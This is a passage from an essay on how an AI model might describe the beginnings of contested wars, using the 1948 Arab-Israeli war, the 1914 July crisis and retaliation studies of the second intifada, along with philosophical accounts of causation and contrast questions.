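Shortening an account can change where it begins. *Document A The 1948 War Two Narratives* (2023), a University of Arizona classroom handout, reuses PRIME's accounts, but its Israeli column opens with the partition vote rather than the violence of the 1920s, the Arab revolt of 1936 and the Jewish refugees in Europe, which all come earlier in PRIME's booklet. The Israeli side's teachers did not choose that beginning. A model with room for only fifty words per side should therefore keep each side's own first event and cut something later.

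A chat reply also can't put two accounts side by side, so one has to come first. Even in the book, English and Hebrew readers would probably both reach the Israeli account first. It is on the left, where English readers start, in the English version, and Haaretz described it as being on the right, where Hebrew readers start, in the book used near Sderot. A model could vary the order between conversations, but a user who asks only once would still see only one order.

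### Objections and replies

Critics of dual narratives worry that they harden the division they describe. A page with two columns suggests that every reader belongs to one of them and that an outside view doesn't really count. The proposal for four narratives shows that PRIME's founders saw the problem. Their pupils, however, had mostly known one account, so a second was an improvement, even if the pilot classes became "even more confident that their narrative was right", as team member Shoshana Steinberg told The Forward. A user with no stake in the conflict, by contrast, may come away thinking that all Israelis believe one thing and all Palestinians another. Careful attribution helps, because "the Arab governments argued in May 1948" is more accurate and less tribal than "Arabs believe".

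A dual narrative can also include falsehoods without marking them. In the chapter on 1917, the Palestinian teachers describe a report that a committee of seven European countries supposedly gave the British prime minister, Henry Campbell-Bannerman, in 1907. They say it recommended keeping the Arab region divided and creating a "buffer state" in Palestine that would be hostile to its neighbours. The teachers present this as fact and add that the recommendations "doubtless" prepared the way for Jewish settlement. Bar-On and Adwan reprinted the passage in 2006 as a sample of the book.

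There is no good evidence that the report existed. The Al-Zaytouna Centre (2017), a research centre in Beirut, calls the document "alleged" and says it appeared in a dossier that Egypt's government published in 1969. The centre's head, Mohsen Saleh, "found no trace or source of it", according to a passage quoted by Daily Alert. The Algemeiner's *Bursting the Bubble of Another PA Lie*, a hostile article that draws on Arab research, says the Palestinian historian Anis Sayegh searched British archives for a month and found thousands of references to the imperial conference of 1907 but none to the document.

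PRIME's defenders could reply that pupils ought to know what the other side believes, and that many Palestinians believe in this report. That is a good reason to mention the report, but not to present it as real. The blank column is little help, since a fifteen-year-old can't check British archives. A model can do better in one sentence: "Some Palestinian accounts cite a British report of 1907, but researchers who looked for it found no trace of it." This keeps the belief in the Palestinian account, where it matters, and uses work by Arab scholars to correct it, so the correction doesn't have to come from the opposing side.

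False balance, presenting two accounts as equally supported when the evidence favours one, is harder to fix. The Jerusalem Post, in an editorial quoted by The Forward, supported the Israeli ministry because it thought the book assumed that "there are no such things as objective historical truths". That objection goes too far, because someone can print two accounts without believing that both are equally true, and evidence could not settle many of the differences. For example, "independence" and "catastrophe" are both apt names for the war, because one people gained independence in it and the other suffered a catastrophe.

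The objection is stronger where the two sides disagree about something that can be counted. A pupil cannot tell from the layout that one figure for Deir Yassin has better support than the other. Giving each side equal space would not help either. In PRIME's later booklet on 1967, the Palestinian account continues for several pages after the Israeli one ends, but the extra length does not make it better supported.

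A model could give two accounts where the sides differ over what an event meant or where the story begins, and a single estimate, with its range, where they differ over a number. That would deal with Deir Yassin and the destroyed villages, but not with why the refugees left, which is both a factual question and the centre of the quarrel over blame. The Israeli teachers acknowledge deportations and the Palestinian teachers acknowledge that people fled in fear, so the two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. To say how much of the exodus each cause explains, a model would have to go through the evidence town by town and report a result that one or both sides might reject.

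## The view that a model should say what the evidence supports

A model that follows the standard of truthfulness would report what it found about the Palestinian exodus even if Israelis, Palestinians or both rejected it. The argument is that disputes over who began a war contain many claims that documents can settle. Giving both versions of a settled claim misleads the user almost as badly as giving the wrong one.

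When Germany declared war on France on 3 August 1914, its ambassador complained that French airmen had bombed the railway near Nuremberg, but no such bombing had happened. A neutral model could decline to discuss the complaint, and a balanced one could report that Germany alleged a bombing and France denied it. Neither reply would tell users that the allegation was false, which is what they most need to know to judge the declaration of war.

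The First World War is one of the best tests of this view, because historians have argued about its origins for over a century and most of the surviving government papers are now open.

### How governments argued about 1914

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb, shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary. On 5 and 6 July Germany promised Austria-Hungary its support against Serbia. Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July and declared war on it five days later. Russia, Serbia's protector, ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France on 3 August, and Britain joined the war on 4 August after German troops entered Belgium.

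The leaders involved knew that whoever seemed to move first would take the blame. Mulligan (2016) recounts in *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* that the French president, Raymond Poincaré, kept his troops ten kilometres behind the border so that no stray incident could make France look like the aggressor. Russia's mobilisation helped Germany's leaders persuade socialists and trade unionists that Germany was defending itself against the tsar.

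During the First World War, foreign ministries hurriedly published selections of their own papers. Scholars who could not see the rest explained the war by national character. The French philosopher Henri Bergson saw it as civilisation fighting barbarism, and the German economist Werner Sombart saw it as heroes fighting merchants. Socialists who opposed the war met at Zimmerwald in Switzerland in 1915 and dismissed the question of "immediate responsibility". They blamed imperialism, a cause that went back so far and was so broad that it made every government guilty.

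The victors wrote their own account into Article 231 of the Treaty of Versailles, which made Germany and its allies responsible for the damage from a war that their "aggression" had forced on the victors. It gives no date or sequence of events. The American delegation inserted it so that the claim for reparations would rest on law and not merely on victory. The German foreign minister, Ulrich von Brockdorff-Rantzau, denounced it as a "war guilt clause", and from then on Germans argued about it as a matter of national honour.

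The German Foreign Office set up a special section to attack the clause. In the 1920s it also published over forty volumes of diplomatic documents, *Die Grosse Politik der europäischen Kabinette*. The editors left out some of the revealing notes Kaiser Wilhelm II had written in the margins, and some of the documents they printed were false.

The series began in the 1870s, after the Franco-Prussian War, and the French editors started theirs at the same point. Mulligan argues that this starting point moved the search for origins away from the July crisis and encouraged historians to blame a flawed international order, in which decades of rivalry made war likely. A reader who began there could check every genuine document in the series and still conclude that Germany's decisions in July 1914 hardly mattered.

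Other governments published collections for similar reasons. France's ambassador in Berlin warned in 1926 that France would lose the contest for world opinion unless it published its own. Harold Temperley, who worked on the British series, admitted, "We cannot, of course, tell the whole truth."

For years historians relied on these volumes more than any other source, because most archives were closed, and those who did so studied diplomats and neglected generals and businessmen. A language model that gives most weight to whatever its training texts repeat most often could make the same mistake. But the rival collections let historians compare several records of the same conversation, kept by officials who later became enemies. When such records agree, they are better evidence than any government's account of its own conduct.

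### What historians made of the documents

By the late 1920s some historians were using this material with more detachment. Pierre Renouvin, a French historian who had lost an arm in the war, wrote that the historian's task was "not to fix responsibilities, but rather to furnish explanations". He still held German and Austro-Hungarian leaders primarily responsible because they had been willing to risk a war, and he did not think Russia's mobilisation was decisive.

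The Italian newspaper editor Luigi Albertini examined the crisis one decision at a time in a study published during the Second World War. He assigned the "final, definite responsibility" to Germany's military planners, whose mobilisation plans made war certain. He also criticised the Russian foreign minister for misunderstanding those plans and the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, for not warning Germany more clearly.

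In the 1960s Fritz Fischer went further, arguing that German leaders had planned a war of aggression from December 1912, when Wilhelm II met his military chiefs in what historians call the War Council. In his view, Germany's leaders feared reform at home and isolation abroad, and had caused their own isolation by threatening their neighbours over Morocco and the Balkans.

Gerhard Ritter, a conservative German historian, replied that Germany had been reacting to encirclement by its rivals. He and other critics also thought many of Fischer's documents could be read differently. The Kaiser's marginal notes, for example, might be evidence of a plan or only of a bad temper. Fischer still won over most of the profession by the 1970s.

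Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) reopened the question for a wide public. It begins in Belgrade in June 1903, when Serbian army officers murdered their king and queen. There is a reason to start there, because one of those officers, Dragutin Dimitrijević, was head of Serbian military intelligence in 1914 and helped to arm Princip's group.

Clark set out to ask how the war came about, not why, and said he did not want to write a prosecution, but he still made sharp judgments. He accused Poincaré of dissembling and Grey of putting Britain's understanding with France and Russia ahead of peace. He also argued that Russia's mobilisation had fuelled the crisis while Germany remained "an island of relative calm" in military terms.

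Some critics complained that Clark had avoided the question of responsibility, but that complaint is hard to reconcile with those judgments. John Röhl, the biographer of Wilhelm II, raised the more serious objection that Clark and other revisionists had set aside much of the evidence about what German leaders intended. Thomas Otte's *July Crisis*, a 2014 study of the same weeks, also disagrees with Clark on several points. Otte called the leaders in Vienna and Berlin reckless and those in St Petersburg somewhat less so, and thought Grey was committed to peace.

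| Account | Starting point | Window | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 231 | German and allied "aggression", undated | The war itself | Germany and its allies |
| German document series | Aftermath of the Franco-Prussian War | About 43 years, to 1914 | The rivalry of the great powers |
| Renouvin | 1904 | 14 years, to the end of the war | Mainly German and Austro-Hungarian leaders |
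| Albertini | Congress of Berlin, 1878 | 36 years, to August 1914 | Above all German military planners, with errors elsewhere |
| Fischer | War Council, December 1912 | 20 months, to August 1914 | German leaders, who planned it |
| Clark | Belgrade murders, 1903 | 11 years, to August 1914 | Shared among the powers and Serbia |
| Otte | Sarajevo, 28 June 1914 | 37 days, to 4 August | Shared, but Vienna and Berlin most reckless |

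A reader could not have predicted the last column from the starting points alone. Renouvin and Clark began a year apart and distributed the blame differently. Albertini went back almost as far as the German editors but still blamed Germany's planners. Otte began with the murder of an Austrian archduke but was hardest on Austria-Hungary and Germany. Careful historians can evidently keep their choice of first event from deciding whom they blame, as long as they include and weigh what happened between that event and the war.

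### What is settled about 1914 and what is not

Historians agree on almost all of the July chronology. They also broadly agree that leaders in Vienna wanted a war with Serbia, that they needed Germany's backing for it, and that leaders in Berlin gave this backing knowing that Russia might fight. Hardly anyone now claims that Germany alone caused the war or that its enemies forced the war on it. Despite their differences, Clark and Otte both hold that no single country or person should bear most of the responsibility.

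One remaining disagreement is about what German leaders intended. They may have wanted a European war while they thought they could win it, or they may have gambled that Russia would back down. Historians still argue about what the War Council of 1912 decided, if anything. A new document could help, although rulers' private remarks in the existing ones can often be read two ways.

Historians also disagree about how to weigh acts that nobody disputes. Russia mobilised before Germany did, and Grey did not give Germany a plain warning until late in the crisis. How much blame each decision-maker deserves depends partly on what he could have foreseen, which evidence can help establish, and partly on what a reader thinks a government owes its allies and everyone else. A truthful model could state the chronology firmly, say that the evidence on intentions is mixed, and tell the user that assigning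 blame is partly a moral judgment.

### Who retaliated in the second intifada

The July crisis involved a few dozen decision-makers who left extensive written records. Researchers can't reconstruct every decision in a conflict with thousands of attacks, but they can count the attacks and look for patterns in their timing. Several teams have done this for the second intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in September 2000.

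In *The Cycle of Violence*, Jaeger and Paserman (2008) used daily deaths recorded by the Israeli human rights organisation B'Tselem up to January 2005. More than 3,200 Palestinians and about 1,000 Israelis died in that period. The two economists estimated how the number of people each side killed on a given day varied with deaths on both sides over the preceding days.

They then applied a test named after the economist Clive Granger. Israeli deaths "Granger-cause" Palestinian deaths if past Israeli deaths improve a forecast of today's Palestinian deaths that already uses past Palestinian deaths. Jaeger and Paserman found this pattern in Israel's conduct but not in the Palestinians'. In a 2005 draft, they estimated that a fatal attack on Israelis raised the chance of a Palestinian death by about 7 percentage points the next day and 8.5 points on the fourth day.

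This doesn't mean that Palestinians were indifferent to their losses. Jaeger and Paserman acknowledged in the draft that Palestinian groups had no central command and that Israeli forces may have stopped many attempts at revenge. To check this, they looked at the Israeli army's monthly counts of attacks, including foiled ones, and again found no link to earlier Palestinian deaths. But they had only 51 months of figures, and monthly totals can easily hide retaliation that came within a few days.

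Johannes Haushofer, Anat Biletzki and Nancy Kanwisher reached a different conclusion in *Both Sides Retaliate in the Israeli-Palestinian Conflict* (2010). They used data on deaths over a longer period and added the rockets Palestinians fired from Gaza, whether or not they hit anyone. They confirmed that Israel retaliated, and also found that after Israeli forces killed Palestinians, rocket fire rose sharply and Israeli deaths became more likely, though their number did not rise.

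Much of the difference comes from what each team counted. The rockets seldom killed anyone, so if a group responded to a killing by firing ten rockets that landed in fields, Jaeger and Paserman's data would not include that retaliation.

The choice of statistical model also mattered. *The Cycle of Violence in the Second Intifada* (Asali, Abu-Qarn and Beenstock, 2017) reanalysed Jaeger and Paserman's death counts, without rocket data, and found that both sides had retaliated. The original model allowed each side to respond to deaths from the previous 14 days, and a weak response spread over so many days is hard to distinguish from chance. The model was also poorly suited to the data, because there were no Israeli deaths on 81 percent of the days.

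Some of the new evidence came from dropping days that seemed to add little, which makes a response easier to find. But two of the three alternative models, all designed for data with many zeros, showed a Palestinian response even with all 14 days included. By the reanalysis's estimates, Israel killed about 1.28 Palestinians in response to each Israeli death, and Palestinians killed about 0.09 Israelis in response to each Palestinian death.

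The evidence now favours the view that both sides retaliated, and that Israel did so faster and killed far more people. Users would conclude that Palestinian violence was unrelated to Israel's actions if a model cited only the 2008 study, and they would not see how much the answer depends on method if it cited only the 2010 study.

### Why the counts cannot show who began

None of this establishes who began the conflict. Jaeger and Paserman's data start on 29 September 2000, when Israeli police killed four people at a demonstration in Jerusalem. Their written chronology starts a day earlier, when the Israeli opposition leader Ariel Sharon visited the Temple Mount, the site of the Al-Aqsa mosque, under heavy guard. Palestinians saw the visit as a provocation. The statistics measure responses within the chosen period, so they can't show what people were responding to on the first day.

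Background conditions also barely show up in such data. Israel occupied the West Bank on every day of the uprising, so the occupation can't explain why more people died on one day than on another, even if it explains a great deal about why there was an uprising. The same is true of Hamas's refusal to accept Israel's existence.

Granger's test also measures prediction, which can differ from causation. If one side strikes early because it expects an attack, its response comes before the provocation. Jaeger and Paserman thought this unlikely in their case. The reanalysis goes further and claims that its results are causal, but even proof that Monday's killings affected Tuesday's would not show who was to blame for the conflict.

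Discover's *Israel and Palestine are Both Fighting Back*, a commentary on the 2010 study, illustrates this with the Second World War. From about 1942 the Allies did most of the attacking, and they finished by occupying Germany, but the commentator still calls their war defensive because the Axis powers were responsible for it. Someone who had only a daily record of attacks from 1944 would misjudge which side was fighting a defensive war.

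Other researchers have looked directly for beginnings by asking who attacks first after a quiet spell. In *Not a Cycle of Violence*, Abrahams, Berman and colleagues (2018) used United Nations security reports to do this for Gaza from 2007 to 2014. They defined an episode of violence as a run of rocket fire, mortar fire or Israeli airstrikes with at least two calm days on either side. Gazan militants began 91 percent of the 312 episodes, and in most of them Israel did not respond.

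Sparrow (2009), in *resorting to violence*, quotes an analysis that seems to contradict this. It found that Israel killed first after 79 percent of pauses in the conflict, and Palestinians after only 8 percent. The two analyses cover different periods and define calm differently. For Abrahams and colleagues, an episode begins when a rocket lands in an empty field, but not when an Israeli soldier shoots someone dead at the Gaza border fence. The other analysis counts only killings, so the shooting ends a pause and the rocket does not.

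Both percentages may be correct. A model asked which side usually breaks the calm should therefore give the definition of calm along with the number, because more data would not settle whether calm ends with the first rocket or the first death.

### A misleading story made of true sentences

Like the narrators of the raids between A and B, a model can shift the blame without saying anything false. It might describe the outbreak of war in 1914 like this:

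> On 30 July Russia ordered its whole army to mobilise. Germany demanded that it stop. Russia did not, and on 1 August Germany declared war.

Russia looks like the aggressor here because the account begins two days after Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia and more than three weeks after Germany promised Austria-Hungary its support.

People make similar complaints about accounts of current wars. *Scholarly Publications and Opinions Through 366-Day War on Gaza (2023-2024)*, a review of academic writing, reports that pro-Israel articles more often mentioned the attack of 7 October 2023 near the beginning. The reviewers argue that this placement misleads readers about where the conflict started. They compared texts but did not test readers, so this effect is their conjecture. They also treat "the Israeli occupation of Palestine" as the undisputed start of the conflict, though that starting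 point is contested too.

Defenders of truthfulness can reply that the account of Russia's mobilisation fails their standard because it is incomplete. No account can include everything, so they need a way to tell which omissions matter. One workable test is whether learning the missing fact would change a reader's view of the events. Someone who had read only about Russia's mobilisation would surely change their view on learning that Russia's ally was already under attack.

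The test becomes less useful as the events get older. The Belgrade murders of 1903 would slightly change some readers' view of Serbia, and the Franco-Prussian War might change some views too. Because there is always an earlier fact that would change somebody's view, a model that included all of them would never get to the events of July 1914.

A model can reduce this problem by giving each event space in proportion to how much it explains, which it can judge by considering what would have happened without that event. Without Germany's promise, Austria-Hungary would probably not have attacked Serbia. Nobody can say with confidence what would have happened in 1914 if the king of Serbia had not been murdered in 1903. The promise therefore deserves a sentence in a short answer, while the murders may not. This is only a rough guide, since philosophers disagree about how to rank causes when all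 of them were necessary for the result.

Stating uncertainty deals with what remains. Asked who started the First World War, a model might reply:

> Austria-Hungary began the fighting by declaring war on Serbia on 28 July 1914, a month after an assassin armed by Serbian officers killed the heir to its throne. Germany had promised its support, knowing that Russia might intervene. After Russia mobilised, Germany declared war on Russia and France and invaded Belgium. Most historians give leaders in Vienna and Berlin a large share of the responsibility. They disagree about whether Germany wanted a European war or risked one while hoping to avoid it, and about how much blame Russia, Serbia, France and Britain deserve.

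This answer begins with a declaration of war but goes back to the assassination and Germany's promise, so the opening sentence doesn't determine the rest of the answer. It takes a position, and its last sentence shows a user who thinks Russia was chiefly to blame that part of the question is still open. It leaves out the alliances and the arms race, which would be a serious omission if the user had asked why a quarrel in the Balkans spread across Europe.

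The three replies depend on the model's judgment about what matters, and a biased model could apply all of them and still favour one side. But they let a critic who thinks an answer is slanted make a specific objection. The critic can name a missing fact and explain why it would change a reader's view, or point to a claim stated more confidently than the evidence allows. Disputes about particular facts are easier to resolve than a general accusation of bias.

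### When the experts change their minds

A different worry is that "what the evidence supports" may only mean what historians currently believe. In 1935, a well-read historian might have blamed the outbreak of war in 1914 on the flawed international system. In 1975 the answer might have been German aggression, and in 2015 it might have been shared responsibility.

Politics played some part in each of these changes. In the interwar years the British historian William Dawson, whose work the German Foreign Office funded, gave up his wartime view that Prussian militarism was the root cause. When Fischer published his thesis, conservative colleagues accused him of endangering West Germany's place among the Western nations and tried to hinder his planned lecture tour in the United States. His thesis surprised historians outside West Germany much less. Clark's book came out in German during the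 euro crisis, when people were again arguing about Germany's power in Europe, and some feared the book would encourage Germans to forget their country's part in both world wars.

New evidence also drove some of the changes. The end of communist rule in eastern Europe opened archives, and military planning papers returned to Germany. In other cases historians changed the question. After the Cold War ended peacefully, some asked how the great powers had kept the peace for more than forty years before 1914, rather than why war had broken out that year. An account of the long peace will emphasise whatever kept Europe stable, but this does not refute an account of how the peace broke down.

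Historians revised their views of German intentions several times, but the date of Russia's mobilisation and the wording of Austria-Hungary's ultimatum did not change. A model can state such stable facts plainly and attribute the less stable judgments to particular historians, with dates. For example, "Fischer argued in the 1960s that Germany planned the war" will still be true if the consensus changes again.

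A model could guard against national bias by giving more weight to conclusions that historians from opposing countries share, but this works only if they reached those conclusions independently. Historians from both countries backed the Franco-German agreement of 1951 about the war's origins, but it also suited two governments that were trying to become allies. Fischer was a German arguing against Germany, which somewhat damaged his standing among his colleagues. National loyalty is therefore a poor explanation of his conclusion, though this does not prove him right.

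## The view that the beginning depends on the question asked

Explaining Europe's long peace before 1914 requires different events from explaining the war that ended it. Philosophers who study explanation have noticed the same thing about much smaller events. The question "Why did the war start?" can mean several things, and an event that answers one version may be irrelevant to another. On this view, a model should work out what the user wants explained, begin where that explanation needs to begin, and tell the user where it began and why. It would still have to get the facts right, but it would not look for one first event that suits everybody.

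### How people pick one cause out of many

The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill held that the real cause of an event is the whole set of conditions that produce it, including the absence of anything that would have prevented it. If someone eats a dish and dies, people call the dish the cause, though it might not have killed a person in better health. They single out the meal because it came last, while the background conditions were already in place.

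Mill noticed that people don't do this consistently. They may stress a chairman's share of the responsibility for a decision by saying that his casting vote caused everything that followed from it, although every other vote on the winning side counted just as much. Mill thought such choices were capricious and depended on the speaker's purpose.

The whole set of conditions is little help to a narrator who needs a first event, because each condition had conditions of its own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation* gives the example of a president shot by an assassin. The president's grandmother had to give birth to his mother before he could be shot, yet nobody would call that birth the cause of his death. People evidently have some way of choosing which condition to call the cause, and later philosophers tried to find it.

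In *On the So-Called Idea of Causation*, a 1938 paper reprinted in a medical journal, Collingwood (2014) distinguished three senses of the word "cause". In the oldest, which he considered the only proper one, a person causes someone else to act by giving them a motive. In the second, a cause is something people can produce or prevent in order to produce or prevent its effect. The third belongs to theoretical science, where he thought it would be clearer to speak of laws and their instances.

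The second sense suggests choosing the cause one can control. Kronfeldner (2014), in *How norms make causes*, explains this with Collingwood's example of a car that stops on a hill because of a loose cable. The hill matters too, since climbing takes more power, but the driver can't flatten it, so names the cable, "the thing that I can put right". People who can control different things will name different causes.

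If people at war followed this rule, each side would name its own acts as the cause, because those are what it can most easily change. Instead, each side usually names the other's acts. The oldest sense of "cause" fits their arguments better, since "they made us do it" is a claim about motive. If Lehi's killing of the Shubaki family caused the ambush of the buses, it did so by giving the gunmen a reason to want revenge. But a motive is not a justification, and using the word "cause" can make the two easy to confuse.

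The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that people instead name as the cause whatever was abnormal in the circumstances. Nobody explains a barn fire by the oxygen in the air, because the oxygen was also there when the barn didn't burn. What counts as abnormal depends on who is asking. A farmer may blame a famine on drought, while an international food agency, which expects droughts, blames the government for storing no grain.

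Hart and Honoré also thought that people who trace a harm backwards tend to stop at a free and deliberate act intended to cause it. An investigator who finds that an arsonist set fire to a barn doesn't usually go on to blame the farmer for stacking dry hay. But Hart and Honoré didn't regard an act as fully voluntary if the person acted under duress, out of duty or in self-defence. In those cases the search can continue further back, for example to whoever made the threat.

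This helps explain why the two sides in a war disagree about its first event. In the exchange of raids between A and B, the search for a beginning stops at A's second raid if A chose it freely, but goes back to B's first raid if A was defending itself. Each side tends to call its own acts forced and the other's free. To decide who is right, a narrator has to judge what A could reasonably have done instead, which is a large part of deciding whom to blame.

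In *Cause and Norm* (2009), the philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe argued that people pick out departures from a norm as causes. They drew on an experiment in which a receptionist keeps pens that assistants may take but professors may not. A professor and an assistant each take one, and the receptionist later has none left to take an important message. Participants were more willing to say that the professor had caused the problem, although both had done the same thing.

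Some psychologists think people in such experiments blame the professor first and adjust their view of the causes to match. Hitchcock and Knobe replied with the example of a machine that short-circuits when two wires touch its battery at once. Only one of the wires is supposed to touch it. People name the misplaced wire as the cause, though few of them can have felt that it deserved blame. So norms can influence which cause people name without involving blame, but blame is often involved because many norms are moral. Someone who thinks the partition of Palestine wronged its Arab majority will notice the UN vote first, while someone who accepts the vote will first notice the shooting of bus passengers.

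Kronfeldner revises Collingwood's rule by replacing what people can control with what they are willing to control. People leave oxygen out of their explanation of the fire because they want it to stay, and they name the children who played with matches because they want the children to stop. By the same reasoning, a government that intends to keep an occupation will treat it as a background condition, while the people who live under it will call it the cause.

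Mill's whole set and Collingwood's control rule don't require a judgment about blame, but Hart and Honoré's test of voluntariness usually does, and so do Hitchcock and Knobe's norms when those norms are moral. So a model that learned to talk about causes from ordinary human writing has probably also learned many judgments about who was in the wrong.

### Asking "why this rather than that?"

In an old joke, a priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies that banks are where the money is. The philosopher Alan Garfinkel used the joke to show that an answer can be true without answering the question asked. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks instead of living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks instead of, say, grocers.

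A contrast question is a "why" question with its alternative spelled out, as in "why this rather than that?" A good answer names a difference between the two cases, since whatever they share can't explain why they turned out differently.

In an invented example, country A occupies a province that country B claims. In March a gunman from B kills A's governor there, and war breaks out within the month.

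| Situation | Chance of war within the month |
|---|---|
| Occupation and killing | 0.60 |
| Occupation, but no killing | 0.30 |
| Killing, but no occupation | 0.05 |

Suppose a user asks why the war came in March rather than later. The killing explains the timing, because it raised the chance of war from 0.30 to 0.60, whereas A would still have occupied the province in April. An answer can therefore begin in March, with the gunman from B as the first person to act.

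Another user asks why war broke out **here rather than in a similar country**, where a gunman also killed an official but no foreign army held a province. Because the killing happened in both countries, the difference is the occupation, which raises the chance of war twelvefold, from 0.05 to 0.60. This account has to begin when A's army arrived, so A acts first. Both answers are correct, and they use the same three numbers.

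The numbers don't give each side's share of the cause, let alone of the blame. The killing added 0.30 to the chance of war and the occupation added 0.55, which together make 0.85, more than the whole chance of war. The two figures overlap because each includes the effect that the killing and the occupation had in combination.

The answer can also depend on the period the question covers. If the occupation continued and each month without a killing carried the same independent 0.30 chance of war, the chance of war would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66, within three months and almost 0.99 within a year. The killing would therefore explain why the war came in March but hardly explain why there was a war that year. If the monthly chance without a killing had been 0.01 instead, the chance over a year would have been only about 0.11, and the killing would explain both. Which factor answers a contrast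 question therefore depends on the evidence as well as the user's wording.

The answer depends largely on the comparison. If the "similar country" had an occupied province but no killing, the killing would again be the answer. A writer who wanted to draw attention to B's gunman could choose that country and leave out the other.

Nobody has a table like this for a real war, so researchers have to compare cases and find out what the people involved were about to do. *Causal Inquiry in International Relations*, a book on how scholars study causes in world politics, emphasises that such work depends on historians' detailed knowledge of particular events.

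The method still helps with 1948, even without numbers. If the question is why five Arab armies entered Palestine in mid-May rather than in the winter, much of the answer is that British rule ended on 14 May and Israel declared its independence. If the question is why the two communities went to war in Palestine while nothing similar happened in Transjordan, the answer has to start much earlier. Britain governed both territories under the same League of Nations mandate, but in 1922 it exempted Transjordan from the provisions for a Jewish national home. This comparison shows that two national movements claiming one country made the war much more likely, but not which claim was better.

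### Institutions that set a beginning openly

Courts and commissions can't wait for historians to agree on where a conflict began, so they often work from a date or rule chosen for a stated purpose.

In Resolution 3314 of December 1974, the UN General Assembly adopted a definition of aggression to guide the Security Council. Article 2 makes a state's first use of armed force in breach of the UN Charter "prima facie evidence" of aggression, but the Council may decide otherwise in light of other circumstances, such as how serious the act was. The resolution also rules out any political, economic or military justification for aggression.

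This rule dates a conflict from the first shot because its purpose is to stop states from shooting first. A government with a real grievance is supposed to pursue it by other means. The resolution doesn't imply that the grievance had no part in causing the war, and a model would be wrong to cite it as if it did.

The definition also covers only states. If it had existed in 1948, it would have applied more naturally to the armies that entered on 15 May than to the gunmen who ambushed the buses, because no state had sent the gunmen. Even between states, it can be unclear who used force first. In May 1967 Egypt closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, and on 5 June Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground. Israel argued that the closure was already an act of war. Anyone applying the definition has to decide whether the closure was an act of war before they can say who used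 force first.

In 1995, South Africa's parliament directed its Truth and Reconciliation Commission to investigate gross violations of human rights, such as killings and torture, committed between 1 March 1960 and December 1993. This period included the Sharpeville massacre of 21 March 1960, when police shot dead 69 people at a protest against the laws that made black South Africans carry passes. The government later moved the end date to 10 May 1994, the day Nelson Mandela became president, which allowed people who had carried out attacks in the months before the first democratic election to apply for amnesty.

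The window suited an inquiry that had to find living witnesses and decide on amnesties. It left out the Natives Land Act of 1913, which barred black South Africans from buying land in most of the country, and the first apartheid laws after 1948. The scholar Mahmood Mamdani criticised the commission for concentrating on individual victims and perpetrators when apartheid had harmed millions through forced removals and pass laws. The commission acknowledged the limit in its report, which described the years it covered as the climax of a conflict that went back to the arrival of European settlers in the seventeenth century.

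Both bodies made their choice of period public, so critics could dispute it. Mamdani could object to the period the commission covered because parliament had written it into law. A model's users can do the same only if its answer includes the period it covers.

### What a model would tell the user

A model following this view would name the window it covers and the question it answers, then mention what a longer or shorter window would add. Asked why the 1948 war broke out when it did, it might reply:

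> This answer runs from the UN partition vote of 29 November 1947 to 15 May 1948, because you asked about timing. Britain was preparing to leave when the vote took place. The next day Arab gunmen ambushed two buses, possibly in revenge for the killing of five Arabs by a Jewish underground group, and fighting spread. When British rule ended in May, Israel declared independence and five Arab states sent in their armies. Starting in 1917 would add British rule and Jewish immigration, which better explain why two peoples were fighting over the country. Starting on 15 May would show why the neighbouring states joined, but it would leave out the many Palestinians who had already left their homes.

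The last two sentences describe what the other windows contain and leave the user with an obvious next question. "Other accounts begin earlier" would be shorter, but a user can't tell from it whether the earlier events matter.

The model puts the killing of the five Arabs in the account itself, although it happened before the window opens. If the model had put it in the closing note about longer windows, a hurried reader might have taken it as optional. That note is for events that explain something else, such as why there were two national movements, and shouldn't be used for awkward facts about the event the user asked about.

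Users often ask only "Who started it?", which leaves unclear which question they mean. OpenAI's Model Spec says that when a request is ambiguous, the assistant should usually attempt an answer instead of first asking what the user meant. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, for example, the assistant should answer for Rochester, New York, and invite a correction in case the user meant a different Rochester. For a war, the assistant could explain the outbreak and add that it has taken the question to be about who first used force.

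However, users are less likely to notice a wrong guess about a war than a wrong guess about Rochester. Someone who wanted colleges in Minnesota will see the mistake immediately, but someone who wanted to understand a war may accept an account of its first week as the whole explanation. The model therefore has more reason to state its assumption when the question is about a war, even if the user finds the extra sentence fussy.

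### Does any real beginning remain?

Some users will feel that this view avoids their question, because they want to know when the war began, not where an account of it might begin for one purpose or another.

Part of that question has a factual answer. Once people agree on what counts as the war, the answer to who fired the first shot in it doesn't depend on anyone's purpose in asking. They can also agree on a threshold. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which many researchers use, records an armed conflict involving a government in any calendar year in which the fighting kills at least 25 people. Another threshold would give some conflicts a different first year, but anyone can apply the rule and check the result.

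A proposed beginning can also be wrong. An event that made no difference to the war can't explain it under any contrast, however often one side mentions it. If nobody wrote the supposed British report of 1907, for example, it can't be the origin of the conflict.

Some events help to explain more than others. The Balfour Declaration helps to explain Jewish immigration under the mandate, the Arab revolt and the different history of Transjordan, while the bus ambush helps to explain little beyond the outbreak of fighting in late 1947. Someone writing a general history has good reason to start with an event that explains more. But that doesn't make the Balfour Declaration *the* beginning, because it had causes too.

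There is little reason to think a conflict has a first event that settles who was to blame, because blame also depends on a moral or legal standard.

### Loaded questions

If the beginning of an account depends on the question asked, a loaded question might determine what the user believes. A user who asks why Arabs attacked Jewish buses will get an account that leads up to an Arab attack, while one who asks why Palestinians lost their homes will get an account that leads up to a Palestinian loss. If Israelis mostly ask the first question and Palestinians the second, a model could answer everyone accurately and still leave each group with the story it already had.

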